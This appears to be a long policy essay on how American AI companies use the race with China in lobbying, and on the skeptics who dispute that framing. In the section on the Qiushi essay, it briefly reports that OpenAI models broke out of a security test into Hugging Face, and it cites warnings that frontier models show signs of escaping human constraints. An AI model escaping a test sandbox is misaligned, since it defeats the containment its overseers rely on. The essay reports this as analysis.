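**Infrastructure.** Lehane warned that if the United States moved too slowly, hundreds of billions of dollars waiting to be invested would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI asked for tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power. It also wanted a national program to build transmission lines, and suggested waiving environmental review on national security grounds for new power plants in special AI zones.

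A second letter from Lehane (2025) that October described an "electron gap". China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. OpenAI proposed a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. It asked the federal government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, support manufacturers with grants and loans, and set up a strategic reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials.

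The electricity gap is the best documented of OpenAI's comparisons, though it overstates the difference in actual output to the extent that China's new plants are solar and wind, which don't run all the time. Anthropic's Chhabra gave the Senate a similar comparison but concluded that China's real shortage is chips. The figures support OpenAI's complaint about slow permits better than its request for public money. In the same letter, Lehane reported that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center program, was securing its planned investment ahead of schedule.

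**Government use of AI.** OpenAI complained that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with a commercial standard of one to three. It wanted faster approvals, quicker security clearances for AI companies, and public funding for models trained on classified data, because such models have no commercial market. It cited China's ambitious targets for using AI in its administration, security services and military. OpenAI hardly needed this comparison, because if the longer review adds no protection, as it suggested, the government should shorten it whatever China does.

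OpenAI wanted the United States to be "winning diffusion", meaning that as many countries as possible would build on American AI. Lehane borrowed terms from sales planning, defining the total market as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the reachable market as every country that preferred to build on "democratic rails".

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was still due to take effect, sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 countries, in the top tier, could import American chips without a cap. Most others faced limits, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but moving many more countries into the top one if they committed to democratic principles for AI. It also wanted those countries to ban Huawei chips. China would remain in the bottom tier, without access to American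 AI systems or advanced chips.

The finished plan matched much of this. According to Transformer, it called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up infrastructure projects and government purchases of AI, and spreading American technology widely. The administration had already made clear that it favored fast development and opposed most regulation, so the match doesn't prove that OpenAI persuaded anyone.

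### Google's list without China, and Meta's with it

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) made much the same requests with little mention of China. It asked for federal law that would override state laws on frontier models, copyright rules that would let developers train on public material, more electricity, faster government purchasing and looser export rules. It referred to "a global AI competition" but named China only in a passage on patents, which noted that Chinese holders were receiving more American patents and that foreign companies could use patents granted in error to obstruct American developers.

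Google supported the other requests with ordinary business arguments. It considered the AI Diffusion Rule a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies, which include Google. It argued that developers shouldn't be liable when customers misuse a model, because developers often can't see or control how the model is used. It also asked the government to combat "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" in the software it buys, a complaint that seems to be about other American suppliers.

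Meta didn't publish its submission but gave it to Platformer. Most of it was about open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta feared that the government might restrict their release, and called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It argued that if export controls covered them, companies like DeepSeek would set the standard that the rest of the world builds on. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Meta also asked for an executive order declaring that AI training on public data is fair use, and urged federal agencies to use open models where possible.

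Meta had made the argument about standards before DeepSeek's R1 appeared. Its *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) predicted that the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part, and argued that the standard should therefore be American. But China can download an open American model as easily as anyone else. Platformer pointed out that researchers had already used Meta's Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta's submission didn't mention. Meta's case therefore holds only if the influence gained elsewhere outweighs the help to China.

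By the summer of 2026, the threat to American influence was easier to see. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* called the world's leading open-weight model. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) described Chinese models as mostly open and cheaper than American ones, with about 90% of their capabilities. Officials in Washington considered banning or severely limiting open models, and much of Silicon Valley objected. A letter posted by Microsoft (2026) that August argued that no single frontier model would decide American leadership, and proposed judging it by whether the country had a strong, open ecosystem that reached every sector of the economy.

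### What Altman told the Senate

The May 2025 hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race", and the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, opened it by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race". Altman (2025) never named China in his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, and said only that an American-led version of AI must prevail over "an authoritarian one". He spent more time on infrastructure and on OpenAI for Countries, a new program in which OpenAI would help other countries build data centers and those countries would invest in Stargate in return.

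In the discussion, Altman said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Lima-Strong contrasted this with Altman's Senate appearance two years earlier, when he openly embraced calls to regulate AI.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the committee that the most important factor in who won the race would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, said that if American companies couldn't get their technology adopted abroad, other technologies would take its place.

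These answers are less consistent with each other than the hearing's title suggests. Altman also told the senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI before the end of President Trump's term. If he was right, broad adoption by foreign customers might matter much less than who reached it first and what they did next. Smith's test makes most sense if progress is gradual and customers have time to become attached to one country's products.

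### Campaigns against state laws

A campaign against a California bill made the same argument to the public in a much shorter form. The bill, SB 1047, which the state's legislature considered in 2024, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

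The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a Responsible Statecraft opinion article critical of the industry, reports his claim that policymakers he talked to in Washington favored regulation at first but changed their minds when he brought up China.

The American Edge Project opposed regulation in similar terms. Responsible Statecraft reported that Meta had spent over $85 million on the group and that the group's advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The group's chief executive argued that a hurried patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

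By 2025 the money was also going into elections. Leading the Future, the super PAC with more than $100 million, promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda". Meta started two super PACs, one focused on AI policy in California and the other on state candidates elsewhere who shared its views.

Unlike these, Alexandr Wang's advertisement about the "AI War" was mainly a request for government action. A QR code under the slogan led to a letter with a five-point plan for winning. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that integrated AI into warfare fastest would win.

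Whether regulation lets China take the lead depends on how long it delays a release compared with how far ahead American models are. The slogans about state laws leave out this comparison. If American models are six months ahead, a safety test that takes three weeks is a small risk, while conflicting state rules that take a year to work through would be a much larger one.

### Winning by selling to China

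OpenAI wanted to sell to almost everyone except China, while Nvidia and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, wanted to include China. According to Axios, Sacks defined winning as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". The stack is the chips, software and models that an AI product runs on. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, similarly said, "Winning the AI race = market share."

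They argue that a computing platform grows as programmers write software for it, because each new program makes the platform's chips more useful to the next buyer. In their view, Chinese programmers who work on Nvidia chips strengthen an American platform, and their employers' purchases fund Nvidia's research. If Washington cuts them off, they will write for Huawei's chips instead, and Huawei can eventually sell its own platform to the rest of the world. Sacks therefore preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the export controls "a failure".

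In September 2025, after Huawei announced a three-year plan for new chips and giant computing clusters, Sacks concluded that China was "not desperate for our chips". Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* argued that he had mistaken marketing for fact. Huawei said that one planned cluster, due to ship in 2026, would contain more than 520,000 of its new chips. But advanced AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and SemiAnalysis expected China's main producer of this memory to make enough in 2026 for at most 300,000 chips of an existing Huawei model. The Chinese government was also then asking the United States to relax its controls on that memory.

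Sacks's remark creates a problem for his own position. Selling American chips to China gives Washington little influence if China doesn't need them, and supplies what China lacks if it needs them badly and can't replace them. The argument for sales is strongest when Chinese chips are good enough to become serious competition but not so good that Chinese companies would turn down Nvidia's.

Keeping China dependent on American chips also requires Beijing's cooperation. In September 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly banned companies from buying one of Nvidia's chips, though few had seemed interested in it. The H200 sales that President Trump approved that December stopped within a year. This is a weak start for the strategy, but the trial was too short to show what years of reliable sales would have done.

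### Opposite policies on chips

The disagreement was already visible in early 2025. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared four companies' proposals and found that all of them wanted to change the AI Diffusion Rule, but in different directions. The table adds Nvidia's position.

| Company | Chips for China | Chips for other countries |
|---|---|---|
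| Anthropic | Extend the ban to the weaker H20 | Stricter limits for countries in the middle tier |
| OpenAI | Keep the existing controls, perhaps add to them | No caps for many more countries |
| Microsoft | Stop Chinese companies from renting them through small foreign data centers | No caps for more countries, but only in data centers that Washington certifies as secure |
| Google | No specific request | Fewer burdens on American cloud companies |
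| Nvidia | Sell them | Sell them widely |

Anthropic and Nvidia both want the United States to stay ahead of China, so their disagreement over chips comes from other beliefs, especially about timing. Amodei designed his policy for the next few years. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AI spreads gradually, as earlier computing technology did, a large and loyal customer base looks like the better goal. An official who came to agree with Krishnan about timing might well switch from Anthropic's policy to Nvidia's without thinking any better of the Chinese government.

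The companies' businesses also differ. Nvidia sells chips, Google and Microsoft rent them out, and Anthropic needs large numbers of them. This doesn't make any company's argument wrong, but it is another reason an official can learn very little about a policy from the claim that it will help America beat China.

Developers agreed much more on the domestic requests, and Google's submission suggests that most of these didn't need the China framing. Conflicting state laws are a nuisance to a national company, and slow permits delay data centers, even without a foreign rival. The framing can strengthen such a request by presenting a company's problem as a danger to the country. It helps most when the argument depends on a comparison. On copyright, for example, OpenAI claimed that Chinese developers could use material that American ones might lose. The strength of that argument depends heavily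 on what Chinese developers can do and how close behind they are.

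## Skeptics who say China is not running the race described

Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about how the United States should beat China, but both assume that China is trying to win the same contest. Some academics and China specialists doubt this. They argue that "race" is the wrong word for AI competition between any two countries, because it has no finish line and discoveries spread quickly to whoever is behind. They also argue that the Chinese government mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy and isn't trying to reach AGI first. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong, because China's government might overlook a real chance to dominate the world by building AGI first, or both governments might pursue that chance even if it doesn't exist.

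### No finish line

The White House's AI Action Plan says that America must win in AI "just like we won the space race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) answer that AI competition has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. Each country will keep adding capabilities, and the other will keep copying them. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, as Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society points out. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win such a contest permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. They think American officials should tell the public if this is what they have in mind.

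Advocates of the race also disagree about what counts as winning. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) lists research breakthroughs, control of the technology's standards, and being first to AGI or superintelligence. One country could easily make the research breakthroughs while another controlled the standards.

This objection weakens the Action Plan more than it weakens Anthropic's position. Anthropic's *2028* paper had already rejected the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and Amodei's argument doesn't depend on one. It requires only that a temporary lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps because AI starts to improve itself or can defeat a nuclear deterrent.

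Arbel and Tokson consider AI self-improvement the strongest argument for a lasting lead, but they doubt it would produce one. They argue that the lead would last only if self-improvement produced exponential growth, and that most technologies run into diminishing returns. They expect that hardware, factories and electricity would soon limit progress, and China may have the advantage in those areas. They add that a competitor would catch up once its own systems began improving themselves.

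That last step does not necessarily follow. If the follower always stays six months behind and AI ability doubles every six months, the leader will always be twice as capable. If growth slows, the same six-month gap will matter less each year. Whether the follower catches up therefore depends on how the pace of self-improvement changes over time, and neither side has evidence about AI that does nearly all of its own research.

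The skeptics have a stronger case on nuclear deterrence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that nuclear security specialists "have a very hard time getting behind" the idea that superintelligence would neutralize a nuclear arsenal. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks that an AI could attack. Amodei had conceded that defeating deterrence might be impossible. The two sides still disagree about how much a country should do to protect itself against something that may never be feasible.

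### Knowledge that leaks

According to Arbel and Tokson, an AI leader's advances often help its rivals advance too, whereas a runner who speeds up usually leaves the others further behind. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

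Arbel and Tokson's best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked on a large scale, so competitors could invest in it with much less risk. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. They think o1 even changed the nature of the contest, because the American lead had until then rested mostly on chips and money, and afterward Chinese labs could compete on algorithms.

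Arbel and Tokson also cite the distillation campaigns against Claude as evidence that a lead in models is hard to keep. Anthropic publicized the same campaigns to argue for tighter rules.

Some knowledge doesn't leak. Arbel and Tokson admit that a few companies and countries have kept their lead in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft for decades, because these depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that people learn only on the job. This exception matters because extreme ultraviolet lithography is what China lacks for making the best chips. Leakage is therefore a good argument against trying to win by releasing better models sooner, but a poor one against Amodei's chip controls. Arbel and Tokson come close to agreeing when they write that policymakers may be right to seek a sustainable lead through chip design, lithography, data centers and power generation.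 They object to treating that lead as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that the government does before deciding how to regulate other technologies.

They also doubt that being first would secure a market for long, because users switch easily between models and the labs change places on the leaderboards every month. They acknowledge strong arguments on the other side.

Graylin, who has worked in the technology business in China and America for 35 years, agrees that models are becoming interchangeable and thinks the advantage will therefore pass to whoever uses AI most effectively. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race, in which the outcome depends on how many people build on a product. Graylin thinks the United States is spending too much on the first two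 while China does well in the others. Like David Sacks, Graylin cares most about how widely people adopt a country's technology, but expects several winners, while Sacks wants one dominant supplier.

Graylin also uses the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, or each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin compares America to a hunter chasing the stag, superintelligence, alone, while China collects hares, such as better factories and hospitals. The comparison assumes that one country can't build superintelligence alone, or can't benefit from it if it does. American developers believe the opposite, so the comparison is unlikely to persuade them.

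### Lead in what?

In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that if China led in AI, projects linked to the Communist Party could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. The lead could be in benchmark scores, cyberattack, cyberdefense, robotics, manufacturing, consumer adoption or sales abroad, and no single country has to lead in all of them. Turning a better model into drones also requires finding minerals, building factories, training engineers and moving equipment to the battlefield.

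Bauschard's example of a lead worth fearing is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure when American systems couldn't detect the attack or recover from it. Anthropic's warning about what Beijing could have done with a model like Claude Mythos Preview is nearly as specific, but it is weakest on how long the advantage would have lasted. Graylin notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon scored about as well as Mythos on cybersecurity tests.

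Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey Beijing. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk losing control of AI, and then considers what happens if they keep it.

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl divides the competition into the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over which technology the world uses, and AI in physical systems such as robots and vehicles. American companies make the best models and control about 70% of the world's AI compute, against about 10% for Chinese companies. But for everyday work such as translation or routine code, the best Chinese models are nearly as good and cost less. Kahl thinks the most likely result is "an asymmetric form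 of AI bipolarity", in which America sells the most advanced services while China spreads cheaper models and puts AI into machines.

Kahl still sees reason for Washington to worry about the contest, even if nobody will win it outright. The essay warns that selling China high-end chips could help it gain ground in those areas.

### What Beijing has planned

The evidence for the second claim starts with China's official plans, the most important of which is the AI+ Initiative. The State Council issued detailed guidance for it in August 2025. The guidance does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The initiative is modeled on an earlier program called Internet+ and aims to get AI into as many industries as possible. Its targets, according to Meta-Guide, are more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

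The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. Even that may overstate the ambition, because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". To a Chinese official, it may suggest a tool with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

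Sheehan thinks the Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and that the AI+ plan fits how the Party imagined the technology six years earlier. In the interview with Thompson, Sheehan called AI "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most. But Americans take each new result as a sign of whether AGI is near, while Chinese leaders, by Sheehan's account, look at the results without starting from that conclusion.

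Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes China as running several races at once: to make models more efficient, to get people to use them, and to build them into physical products. The robot maker Unitree said it had produced over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state-backed venture capital fund. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, told Transformer that most Chinese discussion of AI lacks the "epic, messianic narrative" of one lab carrying humanity into a new era.

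These plans are good evidence of what the government is paying for, but the fact that they don't mention AGI is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe. AI+ is a program for adoption, so it would probably focus on adoption whatever the leaders thought about superintelligence. Not everyone thinks Beijing is so levelheaded, either. An introduction to Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, describes Xi Jinping's belief that AI can fix the country's problems as "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

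### Choice or necessity

The skeptics' other main evidence is that China spends far less on AI than the United States. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Chan put the combined 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin gave rougher totals of over $1 trillion a year for the United States and $50 billion to $80 billion for China.

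China's low spending may reflect limited means as well as doubt that AGI will decide everything. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says limited means are part of the explanation. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, Ng argues, so it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on scale, while China's industrial base and plentiful sector-specific data suit a strategy of wide adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations leaves open whether China has taken its different path "by choice or by necessity", and calls Chinese experts' argument that large language models aren't the best route "self-serving".

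If Chinese labs would spend like American ones as soon as they could get the chips, their restraint is partly a result of export controls. In that case, officials who drop the controls because of that restraint may soon see the labs spend more.

Graylin's better evidence is a choice Beijing made. When President Trump allowed sales of the H200, a chip Graylin thinks is about twice as good as what Huawei was making, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it in order to protect domestic chipmakers. Graylin argues that a government in a hurry to reach AGI would have taken the chips. Nvidia later sold some of them in China, though, so the refusal wasn't complete. And a government that expected a long contest might reasonably give up some speed now to avoid depending on its rival. The episode is evidence against the idea that Beijing thinks AGI is a year or two away, but it is little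 evidence about whether Beijing wants AGI eventually.

### Companies with larger ambitions

Some Chinese companies don't share their government's caution. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported that Alibaba's chief executive gave a keynote in 2025 under the words "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Zhipu has since said that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

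The fullest account of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's aims comes from leaked notes of a four-hour meeting he had with investors in 2026. Bloomberg reported on posts about the meeting, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), but had not verified them. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* takes the notes as real. In the notes, Liang calls AGI the "main quest" and shows little interest in consumer products, which DeepSeek had considered shutting down. The dangers of AGI are not mentioned.

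Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, among others, has observed that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to come from robots learning in the physical world. According to the notes, Liang thinks nearly the reverse, that software will first learn to improve itself and will then solve robotics.

Specialists disagree about how typical Liang is. In the podcast, Graylin said that perhaps "one or two labs" in China think about AGI as Americans do. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people believe, and named Moonshot AI as well as DeepSeek. Chorzempa admits to being an outlier among specialists, but the companies' statements support his view better than Graylin's. Still, it is easy for a company to make such statements, especially when it is raising money. Zhipu had raised only about $2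 billion, including its public offering, by Transformer's count, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

### Getting there without a plan

China could also reach the frontier without its government deciding to. Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, who let American companies do the hard work on alignment and security and then build on it. Graylin counts 10 or 12 Chinese models near the frontier. One came from a food delivery company, which Graylin says started it as a founder's side project and trained it entirely on about 50,000 Huawei chips.

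Competition among these companies may be enough to keep them racing even if the State Council never mentions AGI again. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AI would probably soon match Liu's own specialized work, but that slowing down would be pointless because other companies would build the same models anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," Liu wrote, as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

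The government can also change course and use what the companies have built. Graylin thinks Chinese labs spend far more effort competing with each other than coordinating against the United States, but concedes that the state can direct them when it believes vital national interests are at stake. The state has already pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

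Military use doesn't require an AGI plan either. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defense. Graylin argues that armed forces mainly need tested, certified models built into their working systems. American certification for secret work can take over a year, and recent reports suggest that planners of American operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. Chinese agencies face fewer such delays. If Graylin is right, China could gain a military advantage with models well behind the frontier. Americans would then have good reason to worry about China, but certifying existing models faster would probably help them more than rushing the next frontier model.

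### A warning in Qiushi

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

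Some Chinese readers take the key phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The stronger translation fits the context better, because Qing Yuan had already written that advanced AI agents show signs of continually evolving by themselves. The warning was also deliberate, since *Qiushi*'s website repeated it word for word on November 27 in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

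It also went further than the website had gone that summer. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the incident, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) wrote that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk, but also quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun's doubts. Zhong wrote that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer, and blamed America's market-led approach for neglecting safety. By November, Qing Yuan was stating the danger directly and quoting no doubters. Chinese policymakers had by then been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

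The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest is about diplomacy. Qing Yuan criticizes "certain countries" for repeated rounds of unilateral export controls, praises a new international AI organization based in Shanghai, and suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. The essay calls for firm safety limits and AI that stays under human control, but it also calls for room for industry to experiment and doesn't propose that anyone slow down.

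The essay weakens the claim that the idea of an intelligence explosion is found only in Silicon Valley. It doesn't show that Beijing has joined a race to start one, since Qing Yuan describes such an explosion as a danger that no country can manage alone, and never as a prize. But people who take the danger seriously can draw opposite conclusions, and Amodei, who has given much the same warning, wants the democracies to get there first.

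### What would settle it

China's push for self-sufficiency in chips, which Chan describes as "Manhattan Project-like", shows how it acts when it wants a technology urgently. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures", Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories, and the government supports companies working on nearly every kind of chipmaking equipment. If Beijing decided to race for AGI, it would probably make a similar effort on models.

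The clearest sign of a serious national project would be centralized compute. Chinese labs have far fewer chips than American ones, so such a project would probably have to take chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and give them to one team. There is no sign of this yet. According to the leaked notes, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, perhaps the Chinese lab most committed to AGI, and sold more to larger internet companies. Chan reported that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of the 950PR model in 2026, so DeepSeek's allocation was equal to only around 2% of that number.

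State funding of a single frontier project would be another sign, and DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised $7 billion in June 2026, was a small test. There had been speculation that a national chip fund would lead the round, but instead DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan, nearly half the total, according to the South China Morning Post. Liang told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if the company fails, though ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally.

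A third sign would be secrecy, since a government that thought a model could decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let foreigners download it. Graylin says that officials at first scolded Liang for releasing such a good model to everyone, then changed their minds when it was well received around the world. If Beijing ordered its best labs to stop publishing, that would be strong evidence that it had changed its mind again.

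A secret project is possible, but one on the American scale would need hundreds of thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and other Chinese companies would notice the missing chips. The larger uncertainty is how long Beijing's current policy will last, since these signs show only what it is doing now. Beijing could reverse that policy much faster than it could build the data centers a new one would require.

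## Skeptics who say the story serves the companies

Other skeptics focus mainly on who gains from the American account of what Beijing is doing. They argue that this account helps companies win military contracts and subsidies, gives officials a reason not to regulate the industry, and may protect companies from cheap Chinese models. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls the story a "convenient shield" against efforts to limit the industry's power.

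### Antitrust and privacy law

This argument predates most of the current debate. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of Facebook, Google and the other big platforms, published *US-China AI Race* in 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The report dealt mainly with those companies and described how they had cited the race with China to oppose antitrust and privacy law.

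A news photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to his 2018 congressional testimony. His prepared reply to any proposal to split up Facebook was that "break up strengthens Chinese companies." A year later Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said publicly that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up".

In 2021 Congress was considering several bills to restrain the largest platforms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper calling the bills a threat to national security. The association argued that they would limit mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals, and could force American companies to share data with foreign ones. Twelve former national security officials then made much the same case in a letter. Politico found that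 all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies. None of the bills became law, but the security argument may not be why, since companies this large have many ways to defeat a bill.

In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, warned that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American companies back in the race with China. The AI Now Institute replied that China was regulating its companies too, by passing data protection laws and tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. This reply concerns whether the companies' claim was true, and it doesn't depend on whether they stood to gain from making it.

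Officials have not always accepted the argument that the United States should tolerate monopolies at home to compete with foreign ones. In his 2021 executive order on competition, President Biden said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

### Contracts and appointments

In May 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race language, posted a study with Liu, Hashim and Snell on the preprint server SSRN. They trace cases since 2017 in which technology companies used the race with China to ask for export controls, military work or lighter regulation. Liu wrote the Transformer article based on the study, and Hashim edits Transformer, so the article isn't independent confirmation. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder also supports the center where Liu is a resident journalist. The same funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with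 Anthropic, so the article criticizes people connected to its funder.

Some of the clearest cases involve the military. Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received a $249 million deal.

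Liu also points to government officials who came from the industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was a managing director at Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

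A history built from cases can show that companies made the argument and then got what they wanted, but it is much weaker evidence that they got it because of the argument. The Pentagon had its own worries about China, and in 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, was the one asking technology companies for help.

The most damaging case is Sam Altman's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He made a specific claim and asked for money, and the claim seems to have been wrong, since nine years later there is no sign that China has centralized its compute. But the evidence about Altman's motive is one official's later conclusion that it was a sales pitch, and Altman may have believed a false rumor.

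Companies also seem to have influenced how senators talk. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds that industry witnesses often described AI as a hostile competition between countries and linked American values to unrestricted development. Several senators then adopted that link. At Zuckerberg's 2018 hearing, though, a senator prompted Zuckerberg, so the influence has gone both ways.

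*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likens this lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The comparison works best for claims about what the developers' models can do and who is copying them, because developers know far more about this than senators do. They have no such advantage in judging what the Chinese leadership intends, since officials can ask their own intelligence agencies.

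### Wright's test

In *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, the journalist Robert Wright (2025) reasoned that if companies talk about China to get favors, the company that talks about it most should also ask for the most. To test this, he gave OpenAI's chatbot the comments that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had sent the government on its AI Action Plan. He asked it to rank the three companies by how much they stressed beating China and by how much they sought subsidies or looser regulation. OpenAI came first on both lists.

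Wright admitted that the mismatch in second place might seem to count against his hypothesis, but he took it as support for his existing view that Amodei's hawkishness is more ideological than Altman's. A test that counts a mismatch as confirmation isn't very demanding, and this one covered three companies and used one chatbot as the judge. It also can't separate the two explanations, because a company that truly feared China would also mention it often and ask for a lot of help. Google made similar requests while hardly mentioning China, which is more informative than the ranking.

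### Doctorow on the fear of competition

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their endorsement is hard to reconcile with the view that the companies talked about danger and China only to win permission to go faster.

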